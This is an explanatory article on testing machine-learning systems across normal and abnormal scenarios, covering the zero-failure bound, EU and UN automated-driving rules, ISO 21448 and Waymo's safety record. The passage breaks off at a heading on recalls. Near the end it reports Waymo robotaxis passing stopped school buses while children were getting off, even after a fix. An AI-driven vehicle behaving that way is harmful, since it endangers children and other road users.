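# Normal and abnormal operating scenarios in testing machine-learning applications

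## Normal and abnormal scenarios, and why ordinary sampling misses the rare ones

Testers of machine-learning applications divide the situations a system may encounter into normal operating scenarios, which are routine, and abnormal ones, which depart from that routine. The division matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in driverless cars, chemical plants or forecasts of violent weather. European and UN regulators have written versions of it into their rules for automated vehicles. Developers build machine-learning software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Both the fitting and the testing therefore depend on recorded data, and most recorded data come from normal operation.

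### The basic terms

A scenario describes the conditions and course of events under which testers run a system. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, distinguishes scenarios from scenes. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is the way one scene develops into the next. For example, a scenario might begin with a scene in which a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and continue as she steps out and the car brakes.

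A system's operational design domain is the declared set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual automotive definition from the standards body SAE International, which includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" among those conditions. A taxi service might declare dry city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Abrecht and colleagues also explain that no such declaration can be complete, because a full description of one intersection would include everything from its lanes and traffic lights to the texture of every surface and the angle of the sun.

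The operating profile adds the probability that each scenario occurs in real use. Two taxis with the same design domain can have very different profiles if one does airport runs at noon and the other collects people from bars at two in the morning. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the profile to measure the reliability of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Their measure is the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong when inputs arrive as they do in service.

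A normal scenario lies within the conditions the system routinely meets when everything works as expected. An abnormal scenario departs from routine operation because of a fault, an extreme environment or unusual behaviour by others. It may still fall inside the design domain, like a drunk driver on the wrong side of a street that a self-driving taxi service covers, or outside it, like a blizzard when the service is meant for dry roads. A hazardous scenario, whether rare or common, is one in which a wrong output can cause serious harm.

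The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses three related terms for performance. Reliability is good performance under expected conditions, robustness is good performance under slightly unusual conditions, and resilience is the ability to perform or recover when something unpredicted happens. According to the report, machine-learning researchers have worked mainly on reliability, have recently started on robustness, and have done little work on resilience.

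### Rare, difficult and dangerous

"Abnormal", "rare", "difficult" and "dangerous" mean different things when applied to scenarios. Plenty of collisions happen in familiar situations, and plenty of odd sights on the road are harmless. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) comes close to treating the four words as synonyms. It defines a safety-critical scenario as one in which the automated vehicle causes or nearly causes a collision, or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one, and then lists "corner case" and "long-tail event" as other names for it. The table sorts some driving scenarios by frequency and by harm.

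| | A mistake does little harm | A mistake can do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Parking in an empty, level car park, where a misjudged line leaves the car crooked | Following another car in traffic, where late braking ends in a collision |
| **Rare** | Passing a parked vintage car, which the system labels as a van | Meeting a vehicle that is coming the wrong way down a motorway |

People often overlook car-following as a test scenario. In *Synthesizing Follow-Up Drive Data for Enhanced Road Safety*, Schick and Čičak (2024) chose it for their work on safety-critical test data partly because it is so common on real roads.

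Difficulty is another property, and scenarios in any of the four cells can have it. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025), a paper on simulated training data for driving, distinguishes night, fog and heavy rain, which degrade cameras, from "long-tail" scenarios, which are infrequent and highly varied. Night driving is common but hard for a camera. A tree lying across a dry road at noon is rare and dangerous, though a camera may see it clearly.

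Some dataset builders do record safety and rarity separately. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of unusual driving clips, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model assessed each clip's safety and rarity, then gave the clip one overall score from 1 to 10. Routine driving scores 1 or 2, noteworthy sights that don't affect anyone's driving score 3 or 4, and safety-critical interactions score 7 or 8. Extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision and highly atypical hazards score 9 or 10. The separate assessments are more useful to testers than the overall score, because the overall score ranks a common danger below an equally serious rare one.

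Small changes in what people do can also make a harmless scenario hazardous. *ScenarioCharacterization* (2026), a toolkit for scoring recorded traffic, alters the recorded paths slightly and scores the result again, revealing danger that the original recording did not show. For example, a car passing a cyclist with a metre to spare might be logged as ordinary traffic, but the same pass would have been hazardous if the cyclist had swerved round a pothole.

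### Risk, and the National Academies' proposal

Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the harm it does. A rare, severe event can therefore matter as much for safety as a frequent, mild one, as Abrecht and colleagues note. Engineers following ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in the electronics of road vehicles, rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability (roughly, whether the people involved can still avert the harm).

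The probability in the formula is usually the product of several probabilities. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, Srivastava (2026) multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it gets past the safeguards and does harm, and then by the average severity of that harm. Srivastava wants testers to consider consequences as well as frequency when deciding where to direct their effort. This is sensible advice, though Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

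Few public datasets exist for safety-critical machine learning. The National Academies propose that each new one divide its task into scenarios and quantify the severity of the possible harm in each. The developer would then receive a range of probability distributions over the scenarios, or operating profiles, and would have to train a system whose risk stays below a set tolerance under all of them. If scenario *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ, the system fails in it at rate *e*ᵢ, and a failure there does harm *h*ᵢ, then the risk is the sum of *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ*h*ᵢ over all scenarios.

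An invented example shows why the range matters. Suppose 999 trips in 1,000 take place on clear roads, where the system fails once in 10,000 trips and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. The remaining trip takes place on ice, where the system fails once in 100 trips and each failure causes 100 units. Ice then accounts for about 9% of the failures and 91% of the harm. If a hard winter raises the share of icy trips to one in 20, the harm from ice increases fiftyfold even though the system has not changed.

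Shifts of this kind happen in practice. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so error rates rise when those cases become common.

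The proposal's main drawback, which the Academies acknowledge, is that a single model that must hold up under every profile may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They suggest that systems may have to adapt as the mix of scenarios changes. The partition into scenarios is also a problem. Scenario-driven development, as the Academies describe it, starts from an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios, but Abrecht and colleagues give good reasons to think that nobody can write one for an open road, and the sum leaves out harm in any scenario missing from the catalogue.

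### The zero-failure bound

An application can pass every test in a run and still have a failure rate above zero. Surgeons faced this problem before the builders of driverless cars did. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from *n* patients may still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*.

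The derivation takes a few lines. Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure on one trip, and suppose the trips are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the next. The probability that a single trip goes well is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

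(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For a simpler form, take logarithms of both sides: *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a run that showed no failures. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. By the exact formula, 29 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in 10, 299 support a rate below one in 100, and 2,995 support a rate below one in 1,000. Supporting a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

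If a hazard arises once in 100,000 trips and a system mhandles it incorrectly one time in ten, but never fails otherwise, the system fails about once in a million trips. In a test of 100,000 trips drawn at random from normal service, the chance that the hazard never appears is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10%. The developer therefore sees no failures about nine times in ten, and that result supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times the true rate.

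To support the claim of one failure in a million trips, the developer needs 3 million trips without a failure. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure, so only a much safer system is likely to pass. Even a system that fails once in 10 million trips has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once during the test, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips.

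Those 3 million trips would include only about 30 encounters with the hazard, and the other trips wouldn't test how the system handles it. If the developer could stage the hazard, 29 encounters without a failure would put the mishandling rate below one in ten, and multiplying by the known frequency of one in 100,000 gives the same one-in-a-million bound. But this shortcut works only if the frequency is known and the staged hazard behaves like the real one. It also covers only that hazard, whereas random trips can reveal failures of any kind.

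The bound also assumes that test outcomes are independent, which is often untrue of real systems. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) list several ways in which failures cluster: a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a string of mistakes, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and a worsening environment can push a system deeper into the region where it fails. They also calculate how much confidence an assessor who doubts independence can still have. Assuming independence is safe in some cases and too optimistic in others. In certain scenarios, a spotless record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because if successes come in streaks, a long clean run may amount to very few separate observations.

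### Why the data are missing

Low frequency is only one reason why testers lack data on hazardous conditions. There are at least six:

- Rare events turn up seldom in any log, and because each extra hour of fleet driving brings mostly common scenarios, they become more and more expensive to collect, as *Dash2Sim* (2026), a work on simulating road works from dashcam video, points out.
- Operators spend money and effort on preventing hazards, and the better they do it, the fewer examples they leave behind.
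- Staging the event can kill someone, an obstacle that *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), which presents a dataset of traffic accidents, raises for collisions and near-misses alike.
- Where events do occur, records may be poor or private, and Schick and Čičak blame the lack of standardised collection, worries about privacy, and fear of liability.
- "Abnormal" covers debris, animals, washed-out lane markings, wrong-way drivers, snow and glare, often in combination, so a hundred abnormal examples may include only one or two of any given kind.
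- Nobody has collected data on the hazards that nobody has thought of.

Poor recording can make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or stops it. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, but many logs would record only that it failed. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Successful interventions are also hard to identify from the records. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

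ISO 21448, a standard for dangers that arise without any fault in the vehicle, also addresses hazards that nobody has foreseen. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, developers must show that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is sufficiently low. The second is much harder to show. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets. A detector trained on such a dataset would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. The National Academies see a paradox in trying to collect such cases in advance, because a developer who collects a novel input will usually want to train on it, and then it is no longer novel.

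### What an average leaves out

The standard way to test a machine-learning model is to draw a random test set from the available data and report the share of correct answers. In the worked example, a test set of 10,000 trips has a 90% chance of containing no instance of the hazard. Even if the system mishandles the hazard every time, this lowers its measured accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point on average. If the system gets 1% of ordinary trips wrong, chance variation in accuracy between test sets is about a hundred times larger.

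The average also treats all mistakes as equal. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for a piece of road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, and that an object near the car usually matters more than a distant one, yet common measures count each error once. In the icy road example, the overall success rate of 99.99% does not show that ice causes nine-tenths of the harm. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review of systems that learn to predict traffic, finds that public benchmarks often under-sample the kinds of event that account for most of the risk.

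Training and testing can both neglect rare cases. A model fitted to minimise its average error sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, and a test set drawn from the same source gives the rare cases just as little weight. If the source contains no examples of ice, the model is neither trained nor tested on it.

Random sampling still gives an unbiased estimate of how often a system will fail in ordinary service, provided the sample follows the operating profile, and it is the only one of these methods that can reveal a hazard missing from the catalogue. But it is a poor way to learn about any particular rare hazard. For that, testers have to either measure failure rates scenario by scenario, which means deciding how many tests each scenario gets, or simulate traffic in which the hazard is common and weight the results back to real frequencies. Either way, they lose the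 convenience of a single score. If they deliberately fill a test set with wrong-way drivers, the raw percentage of correct answers no longer estimates reliability in service. To recover that estimate, they need an operating profile that includes how often people drive the wrong way down a motorway.

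## European and UN rules for driverless vehicles

A manufacturer that wants to sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union has to sort its scenarios into categories and show an approval authority how the vehicle behaves in each. The categories come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for type approval. In type approval, a national authority examines one model of vehicle, and the manufacturer may then sell identical copies. The regulation covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. Regulators call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system, or ADS.

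### Four kinds of operation

Under the regulation, nominal traffic scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations in which the system's interactions with other road users are not critical. Critical scenarios involve edge cases or weaknesses in the system and lead to "emergency operation". Failure scenarios begin with a broken component. Nominal scenarios correspond to normal operation, and the other two types to abnormal operation. Annex II, which contains the performance requirements, adds a fourth heading for the boundaries of the operational design domain.

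| Operation | General duty | One specific requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal traffic | Perform the whole driving task and obey traffic rules | With standing or unbelted passengers, keep horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² |
| Critical traffic | Handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in the domain | Detect an obstacle that appears suddenly, such as a lost load, and brake or steer to avoid a foreseeable collision |
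| Domain boundary | Recognise the limits of the domain and anticipate leaving it | On reaching a boundary, make a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the vehicle to a safe stop |
| Failure | Diagnose faults and respond safely | If a fault weakens the brakes or steering, stop with whatever performance remains |

The category of a scenario affects how hard a vehicle may brake. The deceleration limit of 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, helps standing passengers keep their balance, and the vehicle may exceed it in an emergency. A driverless bus must therefore brake gently for a pedestrian at the kerb if it treats her as routine, but if it treats her as an emergency, it may brake so hard that passengers could fall.

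The definition of a critical scenario puts rare conditions and difficult ones in the same category. It includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", but also low sun that dazzles a camera, which can happen on any clear morning.

### "Reasonably foreseeable"

The broadest duty in Annex II is to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, a phrase the regulation does not define. Most of the duty's practical content comes from Annex III, on compliance, which contains a minimum set of scenarios and a method for generating more.

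Some scenarios in the minimum set have exact thresholds. Suppose another vehicle cuts in ahead. The time to collision is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The driverless vehicle must avoid a crash if, at the moment of the cut-in,

time to collision > *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, *ρ* is the time the vehicle takes to start braking (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At maximum deceleration, the gap shrinks by *v*²/(2*β*) before the closing speed reaches zero, and dividing that distance by *v* gives the first term, *v*/(2*β*). The other two terms allow for the delay before the brakes reach full force.

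For an ordinary vehicle, *β* is 6 m/s² and *τ* is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. For a vehicle with standing passengers, *β* falls to 2.4 m/s² in this scenario and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds, or about 61 metres. A robotaxi must therefore avoid a car that cuts in two seconds before a collision would occur, but a bus with standing passengers has no such absolute duty. The rule also applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

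Annex III applies these thresholds in all weather, although tyres on packed snow cannot deliver 6 m/s². A manufacturer that wants to operate in snow would have to document and justify different parameters, which the annex allows.

The rules for pedestrians have similar limits. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, or walking pace. If the pedestrian is faster, such as a running child, and the vehicle can no longer avoid the collision, the manufacturer may have it switch to reducing the harm, provided the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. When something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

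Beyond the minimum set, manufacturers must generate their own scenarios from recorded data or expert knowledge. The annex's examples include animals, debris and shopping trolleys. Engineers can derive critical scenarios by taking the values in nominal scenarios to extremes, or by using standard hazard analysis methods. They should also consider values that don't appear in existing databases, which is sensible because little of the recorded data comes from abnormal conditions. A methodological document from the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2025) describes the aim as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations, building on about ten "essential" scenarios common to all uses.

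The vehicle has only to recognise when it is outside its design domain and stop safely. Inside the domain, this clause does not require the manufacturer to handle critical events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The authority also relies largely on the manufacturer's analysis, which it checks by sampling, so an analysis that is too narrow can pass unless an assessor notices what is missing.

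### Track, road and simulation

Annex III divides the compulsory tests between track and road, and allows simulation as a supplement:

- On a test track, the vehicle must keep its lane, change lanes, avoid stationary and crossing road users, follow a vehicle that brakes to a standstill, and cope with cut-ins. It must also avoid an obstacle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves. One test looks for overreaction: the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.
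- On the road, it must deal with junctions, roundabouts, local traffic rules, temporary roadworks and parking.
- In simulation, no scenario is compulsory. Manufacturers may simulate scenarios that are difficult to stage, but they must show that the simulator's results agree with physical tests, and they cannot use it to replace the compulsory ones.

The annex also lists tests for motorways, car parks and the switch from manual to automated driving, but does not specify whether they should take place on a track or on the road. Each test applies only if the scenario falls within the vehicle's design domain.

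Testers imitate an internal fault by feeding artificial signals into individual units. The annex requires these single-unit tests but does not explicitly require testers to combine faults. Tests of a camera failure during heavy rain, or of two faults at once, would therefore depend on the manufacturer's analysis or an assessor's initiative.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for the test. But the annex sets no general minimum number of repetitions. If each run were an independent random trial, one run without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95%, and ten would show that it is below 26%. So few runs can expose a false claim about the vehicle, but they cannot establish that its failure rate is low.

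### One death in ten million hours

Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the technology. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

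Under the zero-failure bound, a developer would need about 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death to support that rate at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to accumulate those hours. If the developer updated the software during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

Even this is optimistic, because the criterion is based on deaths and one crash can kill several people. If fatal crashes killed two people on average, they would have to be half as frequent, and the developer would need 60 million hours without a fatal crash.

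No manufacturer could produce such evidence before putting a new vehicle on sale. Annex III nevertheless requires manufacturers to show that the vehicle does not increase overall risk compared with manual driving, and that it does not increase risk in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. The second requirement is useful because it prevents a manufacturer from offsetting poor behaviour around cyclists with excellent behaviour on motorways.

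Dividing the permitted death rate among scenarios also makes compliance harder to demonstrate statistically. If a manufacturer divided it equally among ten scenarios, each would have a limit of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Supporting that limit through ordinary driving would take 300 million hours without a death, although the same hours would count towards all ten scenarios. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence, including simulations in which dangerous encounters are common.

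### The valet-parking amendment

Until 2026, manufacturers could sell fully automated vehicles in the EU only under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The amendment adds Annex V, with extra requirements for parking, and leaves Annex II and the definitions of nominal, critical and failure scenarios unchanged.

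These rules are stricter in one respect, because a self-parking car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in it, with no threshold for time to collision. With the braking figures that the cut-in rule uses for ordinary vehicles, the car would need about eight metres to stop from its top speed of 30 km/h, so it would have to go more slowly near blind corners and pillars.

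The failure tests are also more specific than those in the original regulation. Testers interrupt the wireless link to the car park, disconnect a sensor, and induce faults in the vehicle and in the car park's equipment. In a separate test, they cover the sensors that monitor the path ahead.

The collision tests have a weakness in their definition of the "smallest relevant object". Testers place this object on ramps, behind curves and in parking spaces to see whether the car stops. But the annex defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and leaves the manufacturer to specify it. If the system cannot detect a crouching toddler, a test with the manufacturer's chosen object will not reveal the problem. The authority therefore has good reason to use its power to require additional tests.

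### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on dangers that arise without a fault, offers another way to sort scenarios. Assessors under the EU regulation must be competent in its earlier version, ISO/PAS 21448. The standard combines two distinctions, known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous, to give four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers have evidence that the system copes | Developers must change the system or restrict its use |
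| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | The system would behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

A triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system with an underlying weakness. For instance, a camera-based detector may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian when low sun reflects off a wet road. The sun and the wet surface are the triggering conditions, and the detector's poor performance in glare is the weakness. The scenario is unknown and hazardous until a tester finds it, when it becomes known and hazardous. If engineers fix the detector and show that the fix works, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous.

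Sorting scenarios by knowledge avoids some of the problems with the legal categories. Mopeds often squeeze between lanes of cars in Naples, and a robotaxi designed for that city should routinely make room for them. In a city where mopeds seldom do this, the same manoeuvre could be an edge case that forces an emergency stop. The category also depends on the vehicle, because the EU definition ties critical scenarios to emergency operation. If a system anticipates the moped and slows down early, the scenario becomes nominal instead of critical.

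The manufacturer sets the design domain, so fog can be nominal for one service, critical for another and a boundary condition for a third that excludes it. A low count of critical scenarios might therefore reflect a better system, an easier city or a narrower domain. Counts from two manufacturers are hard to compare without knowing the reason for each.

ISO 21448 cannot produce a list of unknown hazards. Developers can only search for them and estimate the remaining risk from how often the search still finds new ones. Tracing a failure to its triggering conditions may become harder with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a Japanese proposal of October 2026 on these systems. Japan's concerns include poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after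 an accident.

### The UN's answer: the safety case

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving and a matching Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, including EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. A country that decides it cannot incorporate the template must tell the forum why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA.

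Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter wait of about a month.

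Draft guidance in *ADS* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, keeps the split into nominal, critical and failure situations. The UN rules differ from the EU regulation mainly in the weight they give to testing. According to the meeting reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

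A safety case is a set of claims about the vehicle, with arguments and evidence for each. A manufacturer might claim that its robotaxi handles cut-ins safely in Naples, argue that it has identified how mopeds and cars cut in there, and support the argument with road data, track tests and simulations. An assessor can then challenge each part separately, for example if the road data came only from daytime or the simulated mopeds never swerve. A safety case works better than a fixed list of scenarios when the categories of normal and abnormal shift, because the manufacturer has to explain why its scenarios fit the place where the vehicle will operate.

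The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers apply it by comparing the vehicle with a reference driver, assessing the vehicle's behaviour directly, or combining approaches. No approach would count as better by default, but manufacturers should explain their choice and account for national differences. Because manufacturers could choose their approach, two vehicles could pass by meeting different criteria.

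Assessors also run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of this part of the draft regulation, would have them choose scenarios based on the system, its design domain and the safety case. They could test inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it, and use simulation within its proven limits. Testing outside the domain is valuable because a vehicle has to detect conditions it was not designed for, such as fog, before it can stop for them. *ADS* (2026) from the standards body SAE goes further and proposes that assessors could identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests.

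The UN text also has gaps. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for guidance that might settle such questions, about two months after the regulation could enter into force.

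### Monitoring vehicles in service

Regulators expect the tests and the safety case to miss some hazards, and they rely on monitoring to find them. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must report a collision that happened while the automated system was engaged without delay if somebody needed medical assistance, an airbag deployed or damage exceeded a threshold. It has a month to report certain other problems that it needs to remedy, such as a vehicle's failure to reach a safe stop. Each year it must also show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before sale.

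The reporting list includes newly identified safety-relevant scenarios. A manufacturer that modifies the vehicle to address a significant new safety issue involving unreasonable risk must describe any scenario it had not anticipated. In ISO 21448 terms, this turns an unknown hazard on the road into a known one. The authority that granted the approval shares the annual findings with its counterparts in other countries.

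Monitoring captures an event only if the vehicle or a person detects it. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to record detected collisions, emergency operation, minimal risk manoeuvres and failures, along with routine actions such as lane changes. If a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist without detecting him, it may not record a dangerous event. Manufacturers must also collect data from other sources, and a complaint from the cyclist might reveal the near miss.

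Regulators are looking for warning signs that do not depend on a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission told the UN group in October 2026 that it had tested such indicators on SHRP2, a set of American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this indicator would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. The indicator is useful for finding records worth a closer look, but normal driving is so much more common that an alarm set to catch most crashes would still go off mostly during ordinary trips.

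Relying on monitoring to discover hazards also exposes people to them. The EU's small-series limit restricts how many robotaxis and shuttles of a new type can encounter an unforeseen situation each year. The limit no longer applies to self-parking cars, so most of the protection has to come from their low speed.

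## Waymo's robotaxis and the stopped school bus

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several American cities. They passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week by October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, used this document to open an investigation into a robotaxi that had driven around a school bus while children were getting off. A stopped school bus is a normal but hazardous scenario for a car in an American city. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the company diagnosed a fault and installed a fix.

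### How many miles a safety claim needs

In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure bound, a fleet must drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

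That gives an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, a developer has to wait for deaths to happen. If *k* people die, chance typically moves the count by about √*k*, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* as a share of the estimate. A 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so estimating their rates takes far less driving.

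| Outcome | US human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event to support a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. Waymo has since accumulated much of its mileage by carrying passengers. Their fares help pay for the driving, but passengers and other road users are exposed to faults that Waymo has not yet found.

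### What Waymo's crash record can settle

At the human rates in the table, 100 million miles would produce about 77 injuries, give or take 17, and about one death. A fleet with only 20 injuries over that distance would clearly be doing better than the human average, but having no deaths might be luck, since the chance of that at the human rate is 34%.

Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers are strongest for injuries. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that, across 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's later claim of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers,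 2026) cites a claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed. But that estimate would have to be about twelve times too high to erase the pedestrian result, which seems unlikely.

Waymo's record on deaths is harder to assess. At two million miles a week, its total would have passed 240 million miles by the end of November 2026. The fleet has grown, so the real total may well exceed 275 million, but that would be enough only if there had been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The national death rate counts every death regardless of blame, and counting this one too raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To leave it out, we would have to compare Waymo with a human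 rate that also excludes blameless drivers.

Crash comparisons also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Why old miles may not count

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who says that RAND's inference from accumulated miles assumes no change in the system or the way people use it. Strigini still agrees with the conclusion that anyone who relies only on accident-free mileage will wait a long time for an acceptable level of confidence.

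Waymo updates its software regularly. One release, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo had replaced it in every car by 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles between those dates. Even if there were no deaths over that distance, Waymo could conclude only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for more than two and a half years to collect 275 million miles on one version at that pace.

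Discarding all the miles driven before each update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But it is hard to know which behaviour an update has changed. Waymo's engineers altered one part of the August release, and the cars began to behave differently around school buses.

### The incidents and the recall

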